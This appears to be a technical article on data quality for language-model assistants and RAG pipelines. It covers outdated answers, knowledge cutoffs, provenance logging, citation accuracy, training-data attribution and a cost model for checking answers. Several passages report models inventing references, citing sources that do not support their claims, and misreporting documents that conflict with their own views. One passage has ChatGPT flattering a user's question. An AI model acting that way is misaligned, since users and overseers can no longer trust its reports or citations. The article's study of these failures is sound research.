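| Fact | Yearly decline rate | Probability of still holding after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| First name | 0 | 100% |
| Surname | 0.02 | 97% |
| Address | 0.10 | 86% |
| Phone tariff | 0.40 | 55% |

An average of about 85 percent would mislead anyone asking about a tariff, where the old value is almost as likely to be wrong as right. A database can instead score each value separately because it stores each value's entry date, which a model does not. The model's cutoff gives only a minimum age for what it learned. Much of what it learned about an official may come from pages written years earlier, so 15 percent is an optimistic estimate.

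How often an answer changes can also vary over time. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, sorted 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer was likely to change, from within an hour to never. For 1,121 of them, the class depended on the circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table, for instance, can change hourly during the Games and not at all between them.

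A system could try to estimate the rate for each question and search for new information only when necessary. But six open models, given no examples, chose the right class for only 29 to 40 percent of the questions. Another model assigned the labels, and they matched human judgement only 76 percent of the time.

### Four clocks

In a RAG system, an answer's timeliness depends on four dates. Suppose a railway company raises its bicycle fare on 1 March.

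| Event | Date | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact changes | 1 March | The company, for its own decisions |
| An editor updates the fares page | 4 March | The owner of the page |
| Software rebuilds the search index | 8 March | The custodian of the system |
| The model's training data end | The previous June | The model's developer |

The assistant quotes the old fare for seven days, three because of the editor and four because of the index. (Practitioners also report embeddings that nobody recomputed after a document changed.)

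ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), from the European telecommunications standards body, defines freshness as the time since the last update divided by the expected interval between updates. Any value up to 1 counts as fresh. If the railway rebuilds its index every seven days and last did so on 1 March, before the page changed, the index scores 6/7 on 7 March and counts as fresh, even though the assistant has been wrong for six days.

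An organisation can put the second and third clocks under a service level, which is a promised limit it measures itself against. ETSI gives the example of a bank that wants 99 percent of transactions to reach its fraud monitoring system within two minutes. In a sample of five, three arrive in time, so compliance is 60 percent. The railway could promise to correct affected pages within two days and index each correction within one more day, which would limit the total delay to three days.

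The railway can do better with its own decisions by publishing the new fare in February with its effective date, as long as the assistant can identify which fare applies today. It cannot promise the same for a new law or a competitor's price, because it may not learn of the change immediately. It also cannot control when a developer trains a model, but it can refuse models whose stated cutoff is too old.

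### Stated and measured cutoffs

A model's stated cutoff is an imprecise guide to what it knows. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tests models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looks for abrupt drops in their scores. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan et al., 2026) uses 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from January 2023 to September 2026. Its measured cutoff is the first month in which a model's accuracy has fallen to its later, lower level.

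| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured date | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | LLMLagBench |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 | LLMLagBench |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | FinCutBench |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | FinCutBench |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | FinCutBench |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | FinCutBench |
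| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | FinCutBench |

A model's knowledge can end before or after its stated cutoff date. The open model gpt-oss-120b had far less knowledge of events from the ten months before its stated cutoff than of earlier events, and when asked, it gave a cutoff of September 2021. Other models have knowledge of events after their stated cutoff, which is why *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) treats a model's release date as the only firm upper limit.

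A model's knowledge also tends to fade over months rather than stop on one day. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall with facts from October 2025 and levelled off with facts from eight months later. Its cutoff also varied by subject: March 2026 for market movements, June for industry news and August for economic policy. Some measured cutoffs are uncertain. When Li and colleagues resampled the questions, Haiku 4.5's cutoff ranged from July 2024 to April 2025.

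Even a correct cutoff doesn't show how well a model can answer questions about the period before it. Li and colleagues asked models for the quarterly earnings per share of 50 large American companies. GPT-5.6 Sol was right for 87 percent of the results published before its accuracy began to decline and 31 percent of those published after the decline ended. Qwen3.8-27B was right for 21 and 14 percent, so it was less accurate on the earlier results than Sol was on the later ones.

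Models also differ in how often they decline to answer questions about events beyond their knowledge. In Pęzik and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95 percent of questions about events after the last drop in its performance, while gpt-oss-120b declined only 32 percent, though it was instructed to reply "I don't know" when it didn't know.

### Models that know the new answer but give the old one

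A model may have learned about a change and still answer as if it had not happened. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models and found that at least 20 had learned about the reform. When asked which province an old address was in, 14 of these 20 answered with just the new province at most 11 percent of the time. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised this figure to as much as 100 percent.

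Where the current date appears in the prompt affects how often models give outdated answers. In a smaller test on 80 addresses, Phan and Nguyen put the date in the system prompt. With reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68 to 100 percent of the addresses. When the question itself began with "as of" and the date, and the models could reason, seven of eight never gave only the old province. An organisation that cannot retrain the model can still make this change in an afternoon.

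These answers also show that the 15 percent estimate for office-holders can be too low even for changes made before the cutoff. Most text about an address in Vietnam predates the reform, and a model trained to continue text may favour the name that appears most often in its training data.

An outdated answer was once true, unlike an invented one. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) calls outdated answers stale recall and invented ones confabulation. A tester can tell them apart only by keeping the former values, as Phan and Nguyen did, so a data steward who overwrites an old value can no longer recognise it in a model's answer.

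### When a document contradicts what the model learned

Earlier studies disagree on how well a current document overrides what a model learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two experiments. In the first, which swapped a name in an existing passage, models answered from memory 47 percent of the time. In the second, which supplied fluent text written to support the new answer, models followed the text 96 percent of the time. The quality of the evidence therefore explains much of the difference.

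Models seem least likely to follow documents about changeable facts, which are the facts for which they most need documents. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper, reports that a fact's changeability was the strongest and most consistent predictor that a model would not adopt the answer in a contradicting passage. Changeability was a better predictor than how well known the fact was.

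Old pages left in the index add to the problem. Phan and Nguyen note that models accept a coherent passage that contradicts their memory, but often answer from memory when other passages support that memory. When they gave models passages from both before and after the Vietnamese reform, small models that had not learned of the reform gave outdated answers to 14 to 30 percent of the questions, compared with 0 to 5 percent for five models that had. The five also differed from the small ones in size or developer, so their knowledge of the reform may not be the only reason for the gap.

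When a firm keeps old versions for past cases, the model has to pick the one that applied on the date in question. For example, a dispute about goods imported in 2015 calls for the 2015 duty rate, which would be wrong for goods imported today. Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, tested nine models on 644 customs documents that Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. The best model scored 68.5 percent overall, but scores reached only 26.7 percent when the prompt opened with a version that did not apply to the relevant date. An English staff handbook should be easier, because the customs documents mix Bangla and English and use two calendars. But a firm that keeps old versions should at least filter them by date before the model sees them.

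In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) examined the internal computation of three open models when a prompt contained both outdated and current information. Each prompt included a line naming a footballer's former club, along with his current Wikipedia page, which named his new club. Even when Qwen3-8B answered wrongly, the page had influenced it. The new club ranked above the old one in some of the model's later layers (the successive stages of its computation), before the old club overtook it in the last few.

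### Live web search

Many assistants now search the web before answering, which helps a great deal but does not make the training date irrelevant. Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in its family, answered 23 percent of a set of open questions correctly without search. With live search, 93.5 percent of the answers it gave were correct. Accuracy ranged from 86 to 95 percent across seven model configurations given identical search results.

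Many of the remaining errors occurred when a model relied on the short extracts in the search results. In August 2026, Luna wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores took over. It had run one search, received 18 results and opened none. Luna answered without opening a page 54 percent of the time.

With identical search results, 6.4 percent of answers based only on extracts were outdated, compared with 1.3 percent when the model opened a page and cited it. Weaker models open fewer pages, which may explain part of that gap. But a direct test supports the link between reading a page and avoiding outdated answers. Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the page itself, and none when the page was in the prompt.

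Search helps less with questions that require combining several changing facts. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, gave 13 models 144 such questions, many chosen because earlier systems had answered them incorrectly. Search raised the score of GPT-5.4, the best of the 13, from 49 to 70 percent. The two leading models failed mainly because the pages they found contained conflicting information, rather than because they couldn't find the right page. Newer models may do better.

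In a controlled version, GPT-5.4-mini scored 71 percent with only the correct documents and 65 percent when Hu and colleagues added outdated ones. Adding newer pages that answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the world, lowered the score to 56 percent, so always trusting the latest page is a poor rule.

Models rely heavily on dates. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated documents without changing their text, accuracy fell by 7.3 percentage points. A website that changes the date on every page to today's whenever its software updates could cause the same confusion, so a steward should make sure a page's date changes only when someone has checked its content.

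The answer keys used to test models also go out of date. Of the faulty entries that Hu and colleagues found in the answer keys, 76 percent were wrong because the correct answer had since changed. A firm that tests its assistant against last year's answer key could mark a current answer as wrong and an outdated one as correct.

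## Provenance and the quality of source documents

When an employee complains that the assistant told her she gets 12 weeks of leave instead of 16, the data steward has to find out where the figure came from. Lineage is the record of which sources and processing steps an output depended on. Provenance also covers where each source came from, who made it and with what authority. Suppose the firm's index holds both the official handbook and an anonymous summary from a shared folder. An answer based on the summary can have complete lineage, down to the paragraph, even though nobody with authority over leave policy wrote or approved the summary.

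### Following an answer back to its source

The steward can work backwards from the answer "You get 12 weeks of paid leave" in four steps.

1. She picks out the claim in dispute, which is the number of weeks.
2. The answer cites a passage from section 4 of the handbook. The log confirms that the model received this passage, and the passage gives 12 weeks.
3. The passage comes from version 6 of the handbook. Version 7 replaced it in January and gives 16 weeks.
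4. The personnel director owns the handbook and confirms that version 7 is in force.

This was a record error because the old version was still in the index. If the passage had given 16 weeks, the search would have ended at the second step with a generation error.

The system has to record these links when it produces the answer, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them later. A usable log needs at least the following fields.

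| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Question and time | "How much parental leave do I get?", 3 March, 10:14 | Finding the policy in force at that moment |
| Model and prompt versions | The model's dated release, version 14 of the system prompt, the temperature | Telling a change in the model from a change in the documents |
| Retrieved passages | The full text of each passage, in the order the model received them | Measuring groundedness |
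| Document versions | Handbook, version 6, owned by the personnel director | Finding the person who can correct the source |
| Answer | The complete text with its citations | Splitting the answer into claims |

Measuring groundedness reliably requires a log of the retrieved text. In the earlier example, the retrieved text supported nine of the answer's ten claims, but two of those nine were outdated. If the steward corrects the handbook and the log has kept only the answer, a checker who compares the answer with the new text will find support for only seven claims and will score groundedness at 7/10 instead of 9/10. The firm might then start adjusting a model that had copied its source accurately. The score can also be too high if a page that the search step never found happens to support a claim that the model guessed.

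The citations shown to users cannot replace the log. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), which reviews audits of AI search engines, warns that a system may retrieve pages that it does not cite. The log also creates a privacy risk, because questions about parental leave, for example, can reveal who is expecting a child. The firm therefore has to limit who can read the log and decide when to delete it.

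A log can record a document's version and owner only if the document has them. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Open Data* (2025) recommends that publishers of public data use version control, metadata that name the publisher, the provenance and the date of the last update, and persistent identifiers, which keep pointing to the same item when its web address changes. For AI agents, which act as well as answer, Darapaneni and colleagues extend the chain beyond the answer to the decision, the action and its effects. They also add an entry each time one agent hands work to another.

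### What practitioners find wrong with the documents

Müller and colleagues interviewed 16 people at two of the world's largest IT service companies, for about 45 minutes each. Most were data scientists, cloud architects and consultants who had built RAG systems for clients in industries such as banking, cars and chemicals. One researcher labelled each problem the interviewees described in the transcripts, and the whole team revised the labels in two three-hour workshops. The team stopped interviewing when new conversations no longer added new information.

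Their abstract counts 15 dimensions of quality, but the paper itself describes 26 challenges in ten groups.

| Step | Challenges | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 12 | Nearly identical documents, missing regions or languages, unclear ownership |
| Transformation | 4 | Related information split across chunks, metadata not linked to its chunk |
| Prompt and search | 6 | Vague questions, outdated embeddings, lost lineage |
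| Generation | 4 | Ignored format instructions, invented content |

Checking documents only for false statements would miss some of these problems. One interviewee worked with electrical signals in which 0 meant "not charging", 1 meant "charging initiated" and 2 meant "charging started". The values were correct, but a model needed the list of meanings to interpret them. Another interviewee found that when chunks were as long as a page, models tended to overlook information in the middle. A third problem, embedding drift, arises when a new version of the embedding model assigns texts different vectors from the old one. Questions and documents then no longer match, even though their text is unchanged.

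Most of the extraction challenges fit Wang and Strong's four categories. Müller and colleagues add a fifth, accountability, which covers document ownership and compliance with law and policy. They argue that the usual division between owners, stewards and custodians assumes that a steward can see how people use the data. Once software has turned documents into embeddings, the steward can no longer see which sources influence an answer, and old text may remain in the index after the owner updates the document.

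Nobody can read a leave policy from its embeddings, which are lists of numbers, but a system can preserve lineage by storing each embedding with the text of its chunk and the document's identifier and version. When a new version arrives, the system can delete the old version's embeddings along with these fields. Lineage is lost when developers omit the fields. Even complete fields show only which passages the model received, and it may have relied on some of them and ignored others.

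Extraction produced 73 coded challenges, more than half of the total, compared with 15 to 24 in each later step. Müller and colleagues infer that companies should concentrate their quality work early in the pipeline. But a count of codes depends on how many different problems people mention and how finely a researcher divides them, and they acknowledge that they did not measure the frequency or impact of the challenges. A single fault in generation, such as inventing an answer when the documents contain none, could spoil far more answers than ten kinds of PDF fault. The interview questions also started from established dimensions of data quality, which suit documents better than generated text.

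A better argument for working on source documents early is that one wrong page can affect every answer that draws on it, and correcting the page repairs them all. Correcting documents would not have helped the models in Roig's test, which made mistakes with error-free documents. A firm can decide what to fix first in its own system by tracing 100 wrong answers through the log and noting where each went wrong and how serious the consequences were. If 60 came from bad documents but concerned canteen hours, while ten came from generation errors and concerned pensions, the firm should probably fix the generation errors first.

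### Whether the cited source exists

Many assistants cite sources for their claims, and these citations seem to show the user each claim's lineage. A good citation has three properties: the source exists, it supports the claim, and the model used it to produce the claim. If the assistant cites section 5 of the handbook, which is about sick leave, for a claim about parental leave, the source exists but doesn't support the claim. The assistant might also write "16 weeks" because that figure is common in its training text, then cite section 4, which happens to give the same number. Comparing the claim with the handbook would not reveal that the figure came from elsewhere.

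The existence of a cited source is its easiest property to check. Databases have a rule called referential integrity, under which an order may not refer to a customer number missing from the customer table. Software can apply the same rule to citations by looking each one up.

Models that cite from memory often invent references. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages of medical text and asked models without web search to supply it. They counted a reference as invented if its title appeared in none of four large indexes of publications. The rate of invention ranged from 10.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4 percent for the small Ministral 3B, and was 35.3 percent overall for the five models released in 2026. Opus 4.8's rate was low partly because it declined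 52 percent of the requests, and 21 percent of the references it supplied were invented. The test was hard because 50 of the passages had been published with an invented reference, so a suitable real paper may not always have existed.

A reference to a real paper can still be wrong in its details. Among references with a real title and a working identifier, 97 percent named the right journal but only 52 percent had the right authors. Models typically gave the correct first author and made up the others. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with every detail correct in 54.6 percent of its responses. Topaz and colleagues suggest that a system copy the whole record from a database instead of letting the model complete it.

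Web search reduces citation errors but does not eliminate them. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten models and research agents from 2024 and 2025 cited, and found that 5 to 18 percent did not work. They then looked for each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy shows that the page once existed and the link is outdated. They treated addresses with no archived copy as invented. These made up 3 to 13 percent of all addresses, though some may have been real pages that the archive never saved.

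When Rao and colleagues let models check their own links with a short program, the share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, gpt-5-nano, ran the same check but kept proposing addresses that had already failed it. Newer models still sometimes recall addresses instead of searching for them. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of financial research, 26.7 percent of the pages that Claude Fable 5 tried to read were on sites that had not appeared in its searches. Recalled addresses failed more often than those found by searching, either because the page did not exist or because the site blocked automated visitors.

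### Whether the source supports the claim

Two studies of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, differ widely on how often the cited pages support the summaries' claims. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected summaries for popular searches in March and April 2026 and split them into 98,020 claims for *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. The cited pages did not support 11.0 percent of the claims. The pages conflicted with 4.1 percent and did not address 7.0 percent, at least in the text that the researchers could retrieve.

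Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September. They estimated that, of the cited statements they could check, the cited pages supported only 56.7 percent. One summary told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, though none of the pages it cited advised this. Of all statements, 20.8 percent were factual but had no citation.

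The two studies differed too much for the gap to show that Google's summaries got worse over the summer. One used long, often complicated health questions, while the other used whatever people were searching for. They also used different checking methods. Agnoli and colleagues used a small judge model that was too strict. In 16 of its 19 disagreements with human checkers, the humans found support that it had missed. The researchers corrected their estimate for such mistakes, but they based the correction on only 100 human-checked statements.

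Agnoli and colleagues also graded the same summaries against criteria written by physicians, and found no relation between a summary's accuracy and how well its sources supported it. Nor does citing sources more often mean that a model is more accurate. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8 percent of its answers about the news and was right 85.0 percent of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 84.7 percent and was right 93.7 percent of the time.

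Models that do well on other measures can still do poorly at keeping their claims to what their cited documents support. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 generally led a comparison on scientific questions but scored only 0.417 out of 1 on this measure. A language model calculated that score using RAGAs, a method whose results have often differed from experts' judgments, as Müller and colleagues note.

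A model may also misreport a document whose claims conflict with the model's own views. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested this by giving models official-sounding documents containing such claims, and Claude Sonnet reported the claims as written only 66.7 percent of the time. A firm with an unusual policy should therefore test whether its assistant reports the actual policy or a more conventional version.

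### The quality of the cited pages

A page can support a claim and still be a poor source. Agnoli and colleagues found that Google's summaries of health questions favoured commercial health sites over academic and government ones. The pages cited in the summaries also scored lower than the top five ordinary search results on four of six measures of credibility, such as whether a page names a qualified author. But Xu and colleagues found that, for popular searches, the cited sites were more credible than the other results on the first page. Both findings may be correct, because Xu and colleagues rated whole websites rather than single pages and covered 19 subjects.

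In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), detection software classified about 16 percent of the readable pages cited by AI search engines as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, so the figure is approximate. Citing a generated page can turn a generation error into a record error. For example, one model invents a figure, a website publishes it, and another model retrieves and cites the page. The second model's answer then has a complete lineage, even though nobody checked the document it leads to.

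### Whether the model used the source

Researchers test whether a model used a passage by changing the passage and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) picked a value, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had answered from memory. By this test, the share of values that came from memory ranged from 1.2 percent for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights to 15.7 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Among the four larger of the six models, 89 to 100 percent of the answers from memory still included a citation.

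These rates depend on how far the researchers moved the date. For one Qwen model, the share of answers from memory was 4.6 percent when they changed the year by two to five years, and 16.3 percent when they changed it by more than a century. Some answers counted as ignoring the source may therefore be reasonable refusals to repeat an absurd date. The largest Qwen model often gave the false year but added that the source seemed wrong.

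Abbas and colleagues also found that a standard program for checking support could not distinguish answers drawn from the model's memory from answers based on the passages. They attribute this to the model choosing citations that agree with its answer when it answers from memory. That is a good reason to expect support checks to fail in ordinary use, where the passage and the model's memory usually agree, but it does not explain the result of their experiment, in which they had removed the original year from every passage. There the program failed to detect that the dates were different, which a better checker might have caught.

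Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied four words from a model's answer into a retrieved passage that it had not cited, then asked the same question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary. The model's citations switched to the altered passage for 9 to 15 percent of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3 percent on a set based on other web pages.

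In the same test, training search agents by rewarding correct answers did not make their citations more reliable. Khan and Bhuyan concede that their result could also mean that models were just following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted words really are in the passage they cited.

Research on a model's internal computation suggests why citations move so easily. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, then copied parts of the internal computation from one run into the other. Citation depended heavily on whether the name in the question, here Uganda, also appeared in the document. The model's representation of the answer mattered less than they had expected, so the citation may come from a process that runs alongside the one that produces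 the answer.

An auditor could also ask the model where its answer came from. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested what a model's report of its source depends on, using four open models. Removing or replacing the document after the model had answered never changed the report. When they replaced the stored results of the model's earlier computation on the question and answer with those from another run, the report always changed to match that run. The models were therefore relying on stored results from processing the question, rather than rereading the document and making up an explanation. This is somewhat encouraging, but Afendulev and colleagues do not claim that the reports are generally accurate.

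The models in these experiments on document use are all open and fairly small, because most of the methods need access to a model's internals. Changing the document doesn't require that access, so a firm can try it with any model. For example, it can change 16 weeks to 17 in a test copy of the handbook and see what the assistant answers. The result matters even when the current answer is right, because an assistant that gives 16 weeks from memory may keep doing so after the policy changes and the steward updates the page.

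### Tracing answers that come from the weights

When a model answers without being given documents, any source for the answer must be somewhere in its training text. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) distinguishes methods that preserve provenance, such as RAG, from methods that try to infer it afterwards. Only the second kind can be applied to answers given without documents.

The simplest way to look for the source of a model's answer is to search the training text for the same words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues built OLMoTrace for this purpose (*OLMoTrace*, 2025), and it can search trillions of tokens. It uses a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the text that lets software look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how the software starts from each word of the answer, finds the longest sequence that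 also occurs in the training text, and discards any match that lies within a longer one. In an answer about the singer Celine Dion, it traced the phrase "Born on March 30, 1968, in" to training documents that contain it.

Searching the training text for phrases from a model's output requires the complete text, which the developers of the leading closed models do not publish. The search also finds only exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that it misses copied code when someone has renamed the variables, because each new name interrupts the match. A match shows only that a phrase occurs in the training text. If thousands of documents contain the words "12 weeks of parental leave", finding them does not explain why the model gave an employee that figure.

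Training-data attribution looks for causes instead. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) gives the usual definition, which asks how the model's behaviour would change if a document had not been in the training data. For an answer a, a training set D and a document d, this can be written as

influence(d) = log p(a | trained on D) − log p(a | trained on D without d)

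Retraining a large model once for every document is impossible, so researchers estimate the difference. If the small change in the weights that comes from training on a document also makes the answer more probable, the document probably contributed to it. In symbols, with L for the loss (a measure of how improbable the model finds a text) and η for the size of the step, training on d changes the loss on the answer by about

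−η ∇L(a) · ∇L(d)

The product is the same in either order, so researchers can also work in reverse, training the model briefly on the answer and seeing which documents become more probable. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, but still call data attribution in general a "fundamental open problem". One reason is the amount of computation required. *LLM generation novelty* found only one earlier study that had calculated such scores for an entire pretraining corpus.

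Testing these methods requires cases in which the source is known. *TRAK* (2023) describes a test that trains a model further on a set of abstracts, selects the facts the model learned only from that training, and checks whether a method can find the abstracts that state them. A method could pass this test by picking documents on the same topic, so Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, trained models on an invented encyclopaedia and added decoys that discuss the same subject but omit the fact in question.

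Even a perfect method for measuring a document's influence on an answer would have trouble with two common cases. If 1,000 documents state a fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each has an influence close to zero. If the answer is a generation error, no document states it, but the method still ranks some document first. A steward who treated that document as the source of the error might change a page that was already accurate.

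*Prototype Language Models* (2026) proposes building models so that each prediction passes through components that developers can link to groups of training documents. This might make future models easier to trace, but it does not help with models that firms use today.

### What content credentials establish

Content credentials are meant to attach provenance to the document itself. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations, publishes the main standard. The software that creates or edits a file adds a statement of who produced it, which tool they used and what they changed. It also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the statement and the hash with a cryptographic key. Anyone can check that the holder of the key signed this version and that nobody has altered it since.

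A signed credential could help a company distinguish its official handbook from a doctored copy. The signature covers the whole file and not individual chunks, so it stops protecting the text once the system extracts it. The system therefore has to check the signature before extraction and record the result with each chunk. A missing credential proves little, since most documents never had one and people can easily remove them.

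A valid signature is no evidence that the content is true. If the personnel director signs a handbook in which an editor has mistyped 16 weeks as 12, the credential will correctly show who issued the handbook and that nobody has changed it since, but the assistant will still answer 12.

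## Fitness for use and setting acceptable error rates

Even if a firm keeps its handbook current and logs every retrieved passage, its assistant will still give some wrong answers, so the firm has to decide how many it can accept. It can base that decision on fitness for use, which means judging data by what the user needs them for. Of the ideas in data quality management, this one may need the least change to apply to language models.

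The harm an error does depends on how someone uses the wrong answer, not on whether a clerk mistyped it or a model generated it. A marketing team that asks a model for 20 slogans can throw away the bad ones, but a payroll office that pays 12 weeks of leave instead of 16 leaves an employee four weeks' pay short. Each can work out from its own task how many errors it can tolerate, without knowing how the errors arise.

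Setting acceptable error rates by fitness for use assumes that someone knows the use in advance, that users can judge whether an answer is good enough for it, and that an organisation can specify the quality each use requires. None of these is certain for a general assistant.

### Uses that nobody planned

Organisations often reuse the data in their databases for purposes nobody had in mind when collecting them. Lukyanenko (2025), in *What is Data Quality? Defining Data Quality in the Age of AI*, notes that researchers widened the definition of fitness for use to cover multiple and changing uses, but that the wider definition still leaves out uses nobody anticipated.

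A question to an assistant does not reveal how the answer will be used. One employee asks about parental leave out of curiosity, and another asks just before she signs a contract with a nursery. If the assistant wrongly tells both "12 weeks", the first loses nothing, but the second may pay for a month of childcare she does not need. The firm could restrict the assistant to approved uses, but it would lose useful answers. It could set the acceptable error rate for the foreseeable use in which an error would do the most harm, but it would pay for checks that most users don't need. It could also publish the error rate for each subject and let users decide whether to rely on an answer, since they know what they will use it for.

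Lukyanenko objects to defining quality by consumers' needs at all. On that definition, a value is only as accurate as someone needs it to be, and that person may be wrong, for example in rejecting a correct figure. Nor can anyone discuss data quality without naming a consumer. Another definition in the literature is how well data represent what their creator wanted to capture. In Lukyanenko's own framework, FACT+, quality is how fairly, accurately, completely and promptly data represent a fact in the world, where fairness includes collecting them legally and ethically.

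The objection is right about accuracy, since "12 weeks" is false whoever reads it, but it does not help a firm decide how many false answers to accept. Lukyanenko also defines data quality as the characteristic of data that affects the appropriateness of decisions based on them, and this definition depends on how the data are used. A firm can measure accuracy against the world and set the acceptable error rate according to the use. Judging data by their creator's intentions works poorly for generated answers, because nobody observed the leave policy and set out to record it.

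### Errors that users cannot see

Wang and Strong adopted the consumer's viewpoint because the consumer ultimately judges whether a product is fit for use. Consumers can judge most products by using them, as when they notice that a new kettle leaks. But an employee who asks a language model about company policy and reads "12 weeks" can only tell whether the answer is relevant and clear. She has to check the handbook to find out whether it is true, which is what she hoped to avoid by asking the model.

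Good writing doesn't help a user judge a model's answer. ChatGPT gave Lukyanenko two equally well-written definitions of data quality. The first tied quality to the intended use. When he asked what to do if the uses were uncertain, ChatGPT praised the question and offered a definition that applied "regardless of its specific application".

Users' ratings are a poor measure of accuracy. Wang and Strong asked respondents how important each attribute was, rather than how satisfied they were, partly because earlier marketing research had found no correlation between satisfaction ratings and what consumers did. A thumbs-up button under an answer also records satisfaction. Complaints can understate the error rate because users don't notice or report every error. If 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and users notice five of them and report two, the error rate calculated from complaints will be 0.2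 percent instead of 2 percent.

Users know what they use a language model's answers for and how much a mistake would harm them, so a firm should ask them about both. It should get the error rate from people who compare the answers with a reference.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a share p of answers is wrong, a check catches a share d of the wrong ones, each wrong answer that someone acts on causes a loss L, and a check costs C. Checking an answer before using it pays when

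p × d × L > C

Suppose 2 percent of a model's answers are wrong, each uncaught error costs the firm €500, and a check that catches 80 percent of errors costs €4 per answer. The expected benefit of checking an answer is 0.02 × 0.8 × €500 = €8, which is more than the cost of the check, so the firm should check. If an error costs only €100, the benefit falls to €1.60 and the firm should not check.

Solving for p gives C / (d × L), the error rate above which checking is worthwhile. This converts a loss into a maximum acceptable error rate for unchecked answers.

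| Loss per wrong answer | Benefit of a check at a 2% error rate | Highest error rate at which skipping the check makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | €1.60 | 5% |
| €250 | €4 | 2% |
| €500 | €8 | 1% |
| €5,000 | €80 | 0.1% |

A firm can therefore specify quality for each use if it can estimate the losses. However, the rule only compares checking with not checking, and sometimes neither is good enough. If a wrong answer loses the firm €500, an unchecked answer has an expected loss of €10. A checked one costs €6, with €4 for the check and €2 for the errors it misses. If the assistant saves an employee only €5 of time compared with asking a personnel officer who is always right, she should ask the officer, because the saving is less than either cost.

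Generated answers can also require more repeated checking than stored records. Wang and Strong mention a large New York bank whose credit-risk database was only 60 percent complete, so everyone who used it had to double-check the data. The bank could in principle have filled each gap once for all later users. Checking a generated answer helps only the person who asked, unless the firm stores the approved answer and reuses it.

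The inputs to the rule are uncertain too. If the firm got its 2 percent from six wrong answers in a sample of 300, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 4.3 percent. The benefit of a €4 check would then be between about €3 and €17, so at the low end of that range the check would cost more than it saves.

### Clustered errors and extreme losses

An average error rate can lead to poor decisions when errors cluster. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that 15 of those are among the 100 answers about staff who transferred from a foreign branch. The error rate is 15 percent for transferred staff and under 0.6 percent for everyone else. If each error loses the firm €400 and each check costs €4, a check is worth €60 for transferred staff and about €2 for the rest. Checking all 1,000 answers would prevent €8,000 of losses at a cost of €4,000. Checking only the 100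 would prevent €6,000 at a cost of €400, leaving the firm €1,600 better off than if it checked them all.

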